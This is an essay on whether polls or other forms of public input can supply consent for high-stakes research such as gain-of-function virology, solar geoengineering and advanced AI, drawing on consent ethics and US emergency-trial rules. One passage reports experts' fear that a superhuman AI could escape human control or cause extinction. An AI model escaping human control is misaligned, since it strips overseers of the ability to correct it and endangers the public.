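# Polling the Public Before High-Stakes Research Goes Ahead

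## Why public consent to risky research is in question

High-stakes research is research that could seriously harm many people outside the project, even if the chance of harm is small. It includes experiments on dangerous viruses, attempts to cool the planet on purpose, and efforts to build very powerful AI. Patients invited to join a drug trial hear what might go wrong and can refuse. People who live near a virus laboratory, in a climate that someone else has altered, or alongside an AI system that its makers cannot control are not asked, and they bear the risk whether or not they have heard of the project.

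One proposed remedy is to poll a sample of the public before a project begins and let the work start only if enough people accept the risk. Signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made strong public support one condition for building AI far beyond human ability. The proposal relies on the idea of public consent, meaning that a population as a whole can agree to bear a risk, much as a patient does. Many people doubt that a population can consent this way. *Unleashed*, a series on risky science in the magazine Undark, takes up the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's question of whether it would be a good thing if people could truly decide together where science goes.

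Scientists and officials have mostly decided among themselves whether risky research should go ahead. When American physicists set out to build an atomic bomb in 1942, most members of Congress did not know the project existed, according to Undark's *For Science That Comes With Risks, a Key Question*. In 1974 biologists voluntarily paused experiments with recombinant DNA, a way of manipulating genes in the laboratory, and then met at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for resuming. Many still admire that meeting as a model of responsibility. Others think the experts limited public participation to avoid burdensome government oversight, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The article itself argues that the governance of virus research was always a political question, and that virologists lost the argument because they treated it as a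 technical one.

### Three fields and their stakes

Gain-of-function research here means making a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Scientists hope it will help them predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. Most work with dangerous microbes poses little risk to the public, but an accidental leak from some of these experiments could start a pandemic. Whether Covid-19 began with a leak is still in dispute. Most of the evidence points to an animal origin, but several US agencies, including the CIA, lean towards a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence. The New Atlantis puts the pandemic's death toll at 27 million, which gives some idea of the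 harm a leak could do, even if Covid-19 did not start with one.

Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, in the hope of relieving some of the harm from global warming. One leading method would put small particles or gases into the stratosphere, imitating a large volcanic eruption. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the planet cooled by about 0.3°C for a couple of years, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The US Government Accountability Office's *Solar Geoengineering* (2026) lists the risks as more air pollution, damage to the ozone layer and changes in rain and snowfall, none of them well understood. The particles fall out of the air, so somebody would have to keep replacing them, and stopping could be dangerous.

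Advanced AI is the third case. Its most extreme form would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Developers hope for faster progress in science and medicine. Some experts, including some who build these systems, fear that a superhuman AI could escape human control, make war deadlier or even cause human extinction. In 2023 roughly 300 prominent figures in AI signed a one-sentence warning that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many academics regard such warnings mainly as marketing. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Undark that guarding against a speculative future threat is cheaper for companies than fixing the harm their products do today.

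Public consent would mean accepting something different in each of these cases. A laboratory leak is an accident that probably will not happen. The effects of large-scale geoengineering would almost certainly cross borders, in GAO's judgement, but it is uncertain what they would be. Experts disagree about whether the gravest danger from AI is real, which makes it hard to say what an honest description of the risk would include.

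### Who decides now

In late 2024, Schulson and Smith tried to name the people who decide whether risky research goes ahead. They said their list was subjective and incomplete, and for pathogens and AI they looked only at the United States. The people they named were disproportionately white, male and professional.

Review of pathogen research began with each university's institutional biosafety committee, made up mostly of scientists. Above it, two federal committees judged whether proposed experiments were likely to make pathogens more dangerous and whether the experiments should proceed. The members of both federal committees were anonymous, and government spokespeople would not say which senior officials coordinated the work. A former federal official called the lack of transparency around one of the committees "totally crazy." Congress had never passed specific limits on gain-of-function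 research.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function work, and Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said at the signing that "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'" The administration then missed its own deadline for writing the rules, as Britschgi (2025) recounts in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued in July 2026, now bars federal agencies from funding research that meets its definition of dangerous. Borderline proposals go to a single national review board, which the agencies had until mid-October to set up. Unlike the panels of 2024, this board must provide its members' names and report publicly once a year.

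The board is still made up of officials and specialists, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. Institutions that propose borderline work need their own review panels, with at least five members who know the science. The policy encourages them to add people from the local community but does not require it. Stopping all privately funded work would take a new statute. Bhattacharya's remark is therefore true only in the loose sense that an elected president said no on the public's behalf, since the procedure includes no step for consulting the public. A ban also carries risks. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy will impede the country's response to future outbreaks. If that is right, the people who would suffer in those outbreaks have not agreed to the ban either.

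In 2024, no US agency clearly controlled solar geoengineering, and decisions about it fell to philanthropies, startup founders and a handful of researchers. Tracy Hester, an environmental lawyer at the University of Houston, described the decision makers as "pretty much the people who want to do it," along with those working closest to them. State legislators have since acted, nearly always to prohibit it. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans, and SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* shows that bans were proposed in 37 states between 2023 and July 2026. A federal bill to criminalise the research did not become law, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*.

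These bans are some evidence that the public refuses its consent, since elected bodies passed them. But Hester and the legal scholar Craig Segall trace them partly to conspiracy beliefs, and a refusal based on a false account of the research is no better informed than an acceptance based on the same account. SRM360's *Beyond the Ban* (2026) describes Hester and Segall's proposed alternative, in which states would require permits for large releases of material and publish every application and decision.

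Meanwhile, one private company announced in 2025 that it had raised $75 million to develop and test releasing particles from aircraft. According to Just Security, the chief executive of Stardust, a startup in the field, has pledged not to deploy its technology without approval from governments, but such a pledge is voluntary. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss climate interventions, a meeting Heatmap News covered in *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and firms increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

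Organisers have cancelled several outdoor experiments, including one in the United States, because of public concern about safety or ethics. GAO mentions poor transparency and a lack of public engagement as a reported reason in one American case. Researchers who do not consult the public first may learn of its objections only after they have spent the money.

In AI, companies made the decisions. Undark pictured the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No federal agency had to approve an AI system before its release, voluntary guidelines covered most of the research, and California's governor had just vetoed a bill that might have slowed development. A year later he signed a milder law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. European Union rules that took effect in August 2025 require the makers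 of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Neither law gives the public a vote on whether a company may train its next model.

### Why nobody can collect consent from everyone

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to a risk after learning what it involves. In American medical research, with narrow exceptions, investigators must explain the study's purpose, its foreseeable risks and benefits, and the alternatives, and must tell participants that they may leave at any time without penalty. An institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on human subjects at a US institution, must first approve the study. Federal rules define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information or samples, so these protections do not cover people who merely live near a virus laboratory.

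Requiring individual consent is impractical when research puts the whole public at risk. A clinical trial can exclude a patient who refuses, but people who object to an experiment cannot be excluded from a pandemic it causes, so their refusal matters only if it stops the project for everyone. If one person in a million refused, there would be 340 vetoes in a country of 340 million people and more than 8,000 worldwide. Hardly any research could pass such a test, even if nearly everyone wanted it. A veto can also put other people at risk. For example, someone who blocks a cooling experiment may leave others exposed to a heatwave that the research could have helped to relieve.

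Many of those at risk could not give or refuse consent, including young children, people with advanced dementia, and anyone not yet born. Nobody could withdraw from an experiment that altered the climate. People also need to know what they are agreeing to, but the new American review board for pathogen research must keep out of its public reports anything that might compromise national security or reveal confidential business information. Some of what it leaves out may be what a careful person would want to know before agreeing.

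The remaining option is a collective answer, which is weaker than consent in the medical sense. If 70 percent of a population accept a risk, the other 30 percent have not consented to it; the majority has decided for them. Democracies settle taxes and speed limits this way, so this objection does not rule out relying on a collective answer. But a favourable poll shows, at best, that most people would give permission.

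### Four ways of asking the public

People who call for "public input" may mean any of four procedures, which differ in who takes part and whether the result is binding.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they do | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll (or survey) | A sample, ideally one that chance selects | Answer a fixed set of questions | No |
| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | Vote on a stated measure | Depends on national law |
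| Public consultation | Anyone who hears of it and cares to respond | Send comments or speak at meetings | No |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample | Answer a survey, study and discuss the issue, answer again | No, unless the authorities commit themselves beforehand |

A poll estimates the views of a larger population. A pollster who selects respondents at random can calculate the likely error, which for a simple random sample of 1,000 people is about three percentage points either way. But nobody has to act on the result, and respondents may never have thought about the subject before being asked.

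Some referendums are legally binding. In 1998 Swiss voters rejected, by about two to one, an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms, so a national vote on risky biology is possible. Other referendums, such as Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, are only advisory in law. Both kinds leave out people in other countries, who could also be affected by a virus or a change in rainfall.

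Government agencies usually offer public consultation. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses to a draft biosafety policy between 19 August and 19 October, after six regional listening sessions and an online portal for comments. As NIH (2026) summarises it, the draft would require institutions to post incident reports on public websites; until now, outsiders have had to request them under freedom-of-information law. A consultation like this can turn up objections that no pollster would have thought to ask about, but it cannot show how common they are, because the participants choose themselves. Laboratory staff and committed opponents have strong reasons to write in, while most other people never learn that the draft exists.

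The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to address the weakness of ordinary polls. Organisers survey a random sample, give the members balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had the chance to study the issue. This comes closer to meeting the "informed" part of informed consent, but the rest of the population still has not studied the issue.

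### What a consent poll requires

Anyone who proposes to poll the public before a high-stakes project has five tasks, and the order matters because each choice constrains the next.

1. Decide whose agreement the project needs, and find a way to reach those people. For a laboratory that might mean a city or a country; for the stratosphere it is hard to justify stopping short of the world.
2. Tell respondents enough about the research, its hoped-for benefits and its possible harms for their answers to mean something, when the experts themselves may disagree about all three.
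3. Word the question so that the answers reflect what people think of the research and not the phrasing.
4. Find out how much risk people would accept, and for what benefit. Someone who supports "research to prevent pandemics" has not yet said whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one would be too high.
5. Settle what will follow from each possible result, including a refusal, before anyone has seen the numbers.

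## Arguments for and against letting public opinion decide

Suppose 70 percent of a well-chosen sample approve of a plan to release reflective particles into the stratosphere. The value of that result depends on how the organisers plan to use it, and people who argue about polling on risky research often have different uses in mind. A poll could play four roles.

The most ambitious role for a poll is to serve as consent itself. On this view the public has agreed, so nobody who bears the risk can complain that others forced it on them. A more modest role is to provide evidence that people would consent if someone could sit down with each of them, as a doctor does with a patient. A poll could also inform officials about the public's values, such as how people weigh a better chance of stopping the next pandemic against a small chance of starting one. Officials would then make the decision themselves.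 Finally, a poll could help test whether a project is politically feasible. A government about to spend ten years on a project would like to know whether voters are likely to shut it down in the third year, even if it gives their opinions no moral weight.

| Role of the poll | What 70 percent approval would mean | What counts most against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent itself | The population has given its permission | Answering a survey is not agreeing to anything, and a majority cannot agree for the rest |
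| Evidence that people would consent | Most people would say yes if someone asked them properly | Respondents may not understand the project |
| Advice on values | Most people think the benefit is worth a risk of this size | A majority's values can be unjust |
| Check on feasibility | The project will probably not meet mass resistance | A small, determined minority can still stop it |

A poll can fail in one of these roles and do well in another. If half the respondents believe a false rumour about an experiment, their answers are poor evidence of what they would agree to if they knew the facts, but may predict very well whether they will protest.

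### Reasons to ask

People who will bear a risk seem to have a claim to a say in whether anyone imposes it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong identifies it as a basis for the Oxford Principles, a leading set of rules for research on altering the climate. Under these rules, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, get their informed consent beforehand. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from the stronger claim that everyone has a moral right not to have other people's actions endanger their health or property. This right can be overridden, but anyone who wants to impose a risk has to justify overriding it.

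This argument supports the first two roles, but it does not fully justify the first. A claim to a say is weaker than a claim to the final decision, and people can have their say by electing a parliament that appoints a regulator. Wong thinks it is unwarranted to conclude that a decision is illegitimate merely because the public did not make it directly.

Even someone unpersuaded by arguments about rights has a reason to poll the public, because science cannot settle how much risk a benefit is worth. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can either send in the only person able to repair it, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas outside, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from it. Venting would kill ten people on average and the repair fewer than one. Standard risk analysis multiplies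 each harm by its probability and adds up the results, so it favours sending the repairer. Many reasonable people would refuse to send a colleague to near-certain death. Being able to supply every number in the example gives a toxicologist no special authority on which option is right.

Judgements like this one are easy to miss in technical advice. According to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), the experts who advised on the Covid-19 lockdown concentrated on deaths and left out depression, missed surgery and domestic violence. Hardly anyone debated this choice in public before the lockdown began. Deciding which harms to count is a value judgement, and pollsters could have asked the public about it. This argument supports the third role, advice on values, and is the least controversial reason for polling.

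The remaining argument is that scientists will lose public trust, and with it the support that future research needs, if they go ahead with something that frightens people. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. People do get angry when they find out that someone has experimented on them without asking. But when the fertility doctor and broadcaster Lord Winston warned that public mistrust of science had reached a record high, the president of the Royal Society told the House of Lords that such claims were largely nonsense, as Times Higher Education reported. A government that polls people and then overrides them could also lose more trust than one that never asked.

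### Pamuk and Charo on who should decide

In late 2024, Undark's podcast episode *Risky Science and Public Consent* featured two people who disagree about whether citizens should decide if risky research goes forward. Zeynep Pamuk, who teaches political theory at Oxford, thinks they should. Alta Charo, an emeritus professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thinks they should not, although she wants them to make some of the earlier decisions.

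Pamuk would rather convene randomly chosen citizens than hold a referendum, because voters often reach the ballot box without knowing what the issue is. She would choose the citizens as courts choose jurors, pay them for their time and perhaps make attendance compulsory. They would listen to experts, deliberate and vote. For a project with planetary consequences, a national convention might have hundreds of members. Organisers have mostly used such methods on smaller matters, such as the right age for cancer screening or whether to bring wolves back to a national park, but she sees no reason they could not work for riskier science.

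She has also proposed a "science court" for questions on which experts disagree. Scientists who think an experiment is too dangerous would argue before a jury of citizens against scientists who think the danger is exaggerated. The jurors would then weigh the risks and benefits by their own values. Banning a line of research would be one option, since she does not think the right to free inquiry is unlimited.

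Charo would divide the work between the public and appointed experts. The public would say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it could tolerate in absolute terms. She would average people's tolerance levels, though averaging raises problems of its own. People show how much they value an existing technology by whether they use it, and Charo mentioned surveys as one possible way to learn how they value research that has not yet happened. After that, she says, "there is an appropriate moment for a handoff" to technically trained regulators and advisers appointed by elected governments. They would include specialists in human behaviour, because a leak is more dangerous if people are unlikely to follow safety advice. She also gives insurers an important role, since a project that nobody will insure may never start.

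Her main example is the gene drive, a genetic alteration that spreads quickly through a wild population and could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, or wipe them out. After her talks, people have told her they worry that a bite from an engineered mosquito would turn them into a mosquito. She doubts that a vote among people with such beliefs would be worth much, and compares it to voting on the cost-of-living index.

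Pamuk agrees that misunderstanding is a serious problem but denies that it justifies taking the decision away from the public. She argues that if scientists release the mosquitoes over the objections of people who do not understand them, those people will fear for their lives and trust science even less. She would help people understand instead. Charo replies that she would welcome better communication, but that at some point ordinary people cannot learn enough to evaluate such questions themselves.

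Pamuk and Charo disagree less than this suggests. Pamuk would not put the approval of a particular drug to a vote, and Charo accepts that many questions mix values with technical matters. Charo pointed out that the mood of an era influences people's fears (enthusiasm for railways and electricity in the nineteenth century, dread of gas and atomic bombs in the twentieth). Pamuk agreed, but saw nothing wrong with that influence. She thinks such feelings about the future belong in decisions about whether to alter the climate or the human germline.

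Their main disagreement is over whether the public can finish its part before the experts start theirs. A survey might show that people would accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that a laboratory causes a pandemic. If some virologists put the laboratory's risk well below that figure and others well above it, whoever chooses the expert panel largely decides whether the public's limit permits the work. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk, and that people can be rational without trusting experts completely. A science court would at least bring the experts' disagreement into the open, but it is unclear how a lay jury would tell which of two confident virologists is right, and the better debater might win. Charo's handoff seems the better arrangement where specialists broadly agree on the odds, but it works badly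 for advanced AI, where the odds are the main thing in dispute.

Neither Charo nor Pamuk treats an ordinary poll as consent. Charo uses surveys for advice on values. Pamuk's complaint about ballot measures applies more strongly to surveys, because voters usually have weeks of campaigning to learn about the question, while survey respondents may have seconds. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, likewise holds that only informed opinion could count as a population's consent.

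### Mistaken and unjust majorities

Charo's worry about the mosquitoes is an old one. When many British parents wrongly feared that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism, an editorial in Times Higher Education objected to Lord Winston's proposal that the public should have the overall say in what scientists may do. It argued that the proposal might work with people who take the trouble to inform themselves, but that many do not and get their information from lobby groups and tabloids.

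Defenders of democracy commonly reply that individual mistakes cancel out in a large enough group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces this argument to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in probability. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 51 percent chance of answering a factual question correctly, the majority will be right about 74 percent of the time, and larger groups do better. But if each voter's chance is 49 percent, the majority will be right about 26 percent of the time, and larger groups do worse. The theorem also assumes that people make mistakes independently, which they do not if they have all read the same alarming newspaper story.

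It is a bad idea to poll the public on whether a laboratory is safe. Asking what chance of a leak is worth running is different, because the answer depends mostly on values rather than facts. But respondents' factual beliefs still affect their answers. A person who thinks that a mosquito bite will alter their genes will also report a very low tolerance for the risk. The objection that the public misjudges the facts therefore weakens the case for any use of polling that depends on understanding, including advice on values, unless the organisers first find out what respondents believe and correct the worst errors. It has little bearing on polls used to assess feasibility.

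A majority can also understand the facts and still want something unjust. In *Research Ethics and Public Opinion*, the political scientist Scott Desposato concedes to a critic of his survey work that Nazism, segregation and apartheid were all popular, and that their popularity did not make them right. Majority approval in a poll would likewise not make it acceptable to test a dangerous technology near a despised minority.

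Desposato still defends surveys, but on narrower grounds. Social scientists have run experiments on hundreds of millions of people without asking them, for example by sending messages to voters to see how they react. His survey asked about 3,000 US residents about two types of experiment, and up to half did not want to be in some of the studies without their consent. This makes it hard for the researchers to say that their subjects would not have minded, though it does not prove the studies wrong. Injustice is a strong objection to letting a poll decide, but a much weaker one to using a poll to test researchers' claims about what other people want.

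### How both sides of the animal research debate use the same poll

If public approval became a condition for research, people with a stake in the outcome would have a strong incentive to produce it. The British debate over animal experiments shows how this could happen. The sociologist Pru Hobson-West interviewed laboratory scientists who use animals and others involved in the debate, and found that all sides wanted to show that the public agreed with them. She calls this a "battle for legitimacy", fought alongside the battle of ideas, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Public opinion polling* (2010). The group, which campaigns in favour of such experiments, concluded that there will always be one poll that gives you the answer you want.

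Opposing sides can each find support in the same poll. McGlacken and Hobson-West (2022), in *Critiquing imaginaries of ‘the public’ in UK dialogue around animal research*, compared how two campaign groups interpreted a 2018 survey that Ipsos MORI carried out for the British government. The animal rights group PeTA announced that the public supports non-animal research, citing the 75 percent who wanted more work on alternatives and the 27 percent who wanted an outright ban, the highest figure in 16 years. Understanding Animal Research concluded that acceptance remained high, so long as the work had a scientific or medical purpose and animal welfare standards were high. Someone can accept animal experiments for medicine and also want more money for alternatives, so each group could choose the questions that suited it without inventing anything.

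American campaigners have fought over rival polls in the same way. In *Unveiled*, Speaking of Research (2021) complained that Gallup had given respondents no context when it found that 39 percent of Americans thought medical testing on animals morally wrong. It preferred a research foundation's poll, which put the figure at 18 percent with a question that mentioned humane use and lifesaving medicines. Five years later, the other side complained about an Ipsos poll commissioned by a coalition trying to stop the conversion of an Oregon primate laboratory into a sanctuary. In *Inside the Poll Built to Save an Oregon Primate Lab*, Soffes (2026) attacked the poll's sponsor, sample and wording on behalf of the campaign group Rise for Animals. Soffes preferred Gallup, whose latest poll showed a record low of 45 percent who found such testing morally acceptable, but also quoted figures from the disputed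 poll where they helped, such as the quarter of respondents who said animal research is never okay.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than campaigners run the polls. In the mid-2000s the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, recommended that public funders pay for independent research on attitudes to animal experiments, with close attention to what respondents already know. In 2010 Understanding Animal Research was still waiting for that research. Independence would not be enough, though, since the 2018 survey was a government survey. Someone would also have to announce in advance which question counts and what result would be high enough.

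McGlacken and Hobson-West object more fundamentally that polls treat opinions as fixed objects for a pollster to collect. They read 159 responses to a request for writing about animal research from the Mass Observation Project, an archive to which volunteers across Britain send accounts of everyday life. Many writers questioned themselves as they went along. One hoped that the experiments behind modern medicines had been respectful, then dismissed the hope as "a bit of middle class kidding myself." A tick-box survey would probably have recorded that person as a supporter and left out the doubt. The project's volunteers are disproportionately older, female and from the south-east of England, so their writing cannot be used to estimate how common such ambivalence is.

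### Whether an answer can be an agreement

A patient who signs a consent form knows that signing lets the researchers begin. People who answer a survey usually think they are giving an opinion that will have no particular consequence. They have not authorised anything, and the millions of people outside the sample have not even given an opinion. If the poll were binding and respondents were told so, they would know that their answers counted, but they would still be deciding for people who were not asked.

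Wong distinguishes three senses of consent to altering the climate, including explicit and implied consent. Explicit consent is actual, informed agreement, which a poll cannot supply for people outside the sample. Implied consent is agreement inferred from how people behave in similar situations. For example, someone might infer that people who live with the risks of an existing technology accept a new one that is about as risky. Wong doubts that such comparisons work, since they require an objective scale for comparing risks and assume that people's values stay the same across domains and over time. A poll has an advantage here because respondents answer questions about the project itself.

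Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions. The second role in the table falls under this heading. Philosophers who appeal to hypothetical consent usually have to guess what people would say, so survey data should be an improvement. But it is unclear why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone. One answer is that the imagined conditions are fair, and that a decision people would reach in fair conditions is a good one. Wong notes that the fairness alone may then justify the decision, which would make the consent redundant.

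Polls are more useful as evidence against going ahead than as evidence for it. If a careful poll shows that most people would refuse, nobody can honestly go ahead on the assumption that they would have agreed. Even if most would accept, the organisers still lack permission from the others.

### What a majority can do to a minority

The hardest objection is that people who disapprove of a project would still bear its risk. If 70 percent of the world's 8 billion people approved, 2.4 billion would bear the risk without agreeing to it. Even at 99 percent approval, there would be 80 million dissenters, roughly the population of Germany. If the project gave each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, an average of 2,400 of the people who said no would die at 70 percent approval.

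Requiring unanimity would avoid this, but by the same principle people could also veto everyday activities. Hansson observes that if actual consent were necessary, you could veto my driving a car in your town and I could veto your heating your house with coal, since each activity puts the other person at some risk. The result would be "a society of stalemates." Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

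Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, wanted individual rights to set strict limits on what people may do to one another. He nonetheless argued against prohibiting every act that crosses someone's boundaries without their prior consent, because identifying the future victims and negotiating with them may be impossible or hugely expensive, and a ban would lose the benefits of many worthwhile acts. He considered allowing such acts if those responsible compensate the people they harm. That might work for a factory, but not for a project that could kill more people than anyone could compensate, and Nozick recognised that some injuries are beyond compensation.

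Nozick considered the idea that a risk violates nobody's rights if its expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is below some cutoff. He saw that such a cutoff would also permit small thefts, and no believer in rights thinks a theft is permissible because it is small. For example, if a death is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of causing it is an expected harm of $10. Any cutoff high enough to allow that risk would also allow a thief to take $9 from you for certain.

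Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson to show other problems with thresholds. Somebody plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person, the gun does not fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Most people would say that this violated the sleeper's rights even though it caused no harm. If the player first picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, the risk becomes tiny, but playing the game for fun is still indefensible. Making toast also carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but nobody objects to that, so the size of the risk cannot explain why one is acceptable and the other is not.

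Another of Smith's cases, taken from the philosopher David McCarthy, is closer to high-stakes research. A man can dump a toxic chemical into a pond he shares with one neighbour, giving the neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet if the million risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or nearly two in three. A project that spreads a small risk over the whole world is like dumping in the river. With a pandemic, however, the risks are not independent, so probably nobody dies, but there is a small chance that millions do. Hansson points out that averages are little comfort with disasters of that size, because there are too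 few of them for the losses to even out.

Besides the threshold, *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines another way out of paralysis, which is to deny that rights are absolute. McCarthy accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right but holds that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. This fits the case of the toxic chemical, but it oddly implies that wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe your neighbours' rights. Smith objects that rights would then count for very little. The important point for polling is that the justification has to come from the reasons for the project. If 70 percent of a town voted to play roulette on the other 30 percent, their vote would not be a reason of the right kind, however sincere they were.

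Hansson proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage." Requiring only that a risk bring a greater benefit to somebody would let us sacrifice one person for others. Requiring that each risk benefit the very person who bears it would stop all traffic. Hansson's rule instead lets people exchange risks. I accept the risk from your driving because you accept the risk from mine, and I may live near a factory whose products I never buy while someone else lives near the one that supplies me. The system must also be equitable, because people could gain from it and still be treated unfairly, for example if one class did all the dangerous work and gained only slightly from it.

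Telling the dissenting 2.4 billion that the arrangement benefits them too, and that they get a fair share, is a better reply than pointing out that they lost the vote. An approval rate alone doesn't show whether everyone benefits. Seventy percent approval is consistent with everyone gaining, but also with a large majority gaining at the expense of those who live downwind. A poll could help to tell these situations apart if it separately reported the answers of the people who would carry most of the risk. Wong similarly distinguishes whether a decision is legitimate from whether the risk is justified to each person who bears it. A majority may help with the first question but does not settle the second.

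### Foreigners, future people and the cost of refusing

Most polls are national, which makes the minority problem worse. If only Americans voted on a change to the stratosphere, more than 95 percent of the people affected would have no say. *The Ethics of Geoengineering*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Dale Jamieson, presents the strictest version of the objection, that it is wrong to change the climate of poor countries without their consent even if they benefit. Poor countries had no say in the emissions that caused the warming and gained little from them, and the rich countries that did gain would probably decide about cooling too. But according to the notes, it would be very hard to design a procedure that included everyone.

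People not yet born can consent only hypothetically. To rely on such consent, we would have to know how they would want to handle risk, and Hansson notes that philosophers have never agreed on a single rule that reasonable people would choose for making decisions under uncertainty. A poll can measure how much people alive today care about their descendants, which is useful advice on values, but it cannot measure what those descendants would want.

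Refusing research can also harm people who never agreed to the refusal, so either a majority or a minority would be deciding for others. How much this matters depends partly on whether causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. Hansson insists that it matters who imposes a risk on whom. This suggests that a laboratory whose virus escapes has wronged people in a way that a cautious regulator has not, though anyone who cares only about the number of deaths will disagree.

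The distinction is less helpful for the climate, where people already impose a risk on one another by burning fossil fuels, so doing nothing is not neutral. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that a refusal to allow solar geoengineering can be overridden when those refusing are the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. This argument has some force against a wealthy, high-emitting country that vetoes a measure to protect others from the warming it caused, but none against a low-emitting country that fears geoengineering would disrupt its rainfall. It also does not apply easily to pathogens or AI, since people who object to a virus experiment have not usually done anything to cause the next pandemic.

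## Emergency medical trials: where the public is already asked first

Since 1996, US regulators have let researchers test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, provided the researchers first consult the local community. Under this rule, the exception from informed consent (EFIC), researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of people, and review boards have had to decide what to do with the answers. The trials are far smaller than a climate experiment.

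Someone in cardiac arrest cannot give consent, and by the time a doctor finds a relative, the treatment may be useless. Some researchers used to rely on "deferred consent", enrolling patients first and asking for permission to continue later. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) describes a study that enrolled 531 patients this way, in which only six families reacted badly. US regulators nonetheless stopped accepting the method in 1993. According to *Research Without Consent* (2003), resuscitation research in the country then nearly stopped for almost four years.

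When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, wrote the new rule, an industry group asked it to reconsider deferred consent. The FDA refused because patients who learn about a treatment only afterwards had no chance to prevent it. On this view, the rarity of later complaints does not show that patients consented.

### What the rule requires

eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives the text in force in August 2026. The decision belongs to an institutional review board (IRB), which may approve a trial without individual consent only if it finds that:

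- the patients' lives are in danger, and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients cannot consent, treatment must start before a legal representative could do so, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance;
- taking part could directly benefit the patients, at a risk that is reasonable given their condition and the alternatives;
- the researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.

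A physician who has no part in the trial must agree with the board, and FDA must authorise the trial in writing. Researchers must commit to looking for the patient's legal representative in the time available. If they cannot find one, they must try to reach a family member, who can keep the patient out of the trial by objecting. An independent committee monitors the data.

The requirement of direct benefit makes these trials easier to defend than most high-stakes research. A patient bleeding to death in an ambulance may get better treatment by being in the trial, whereas people living near a virus laboratory bear a risk and, at best, share in the research's benefits to everyone.

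The rule adds two duties towards the public. Community consultation is a two-way discussion held before the board decides, such as a town hall meeting where residents question the investigators. Public disclosure is a one-way announcement, such as a newspaper advertisement, which researchers must make before the trial starts and again, with the results, after it ends.

FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), the agency's guidance on the rule, distinguishes two communities that researchers must consult, people in the area where the trial will take place and people likely to end up in the trial. For a trial on traumatic injuries, the second group might include teenage boys, who are more likely than most people to have serious car accidents. The guidance lists surveys alongside public meetings, focus groups, interactive websites and radio phone-ins.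 The rule therefore does not require a poll, although most investigators have used surveys for at least part of their consultation.

### Advice to a board

FDA treats consultation as a chance for people who resemble the future patients to hear about the trial and comment on it, not as a form of consent. In its guidance, FDA defines "community consent" as the idea that a community's leaders can agree on behalf of its members, and holds that no community can do this. In the terms of the previous section, these surveys provide advice to the decision makers rather than permission.

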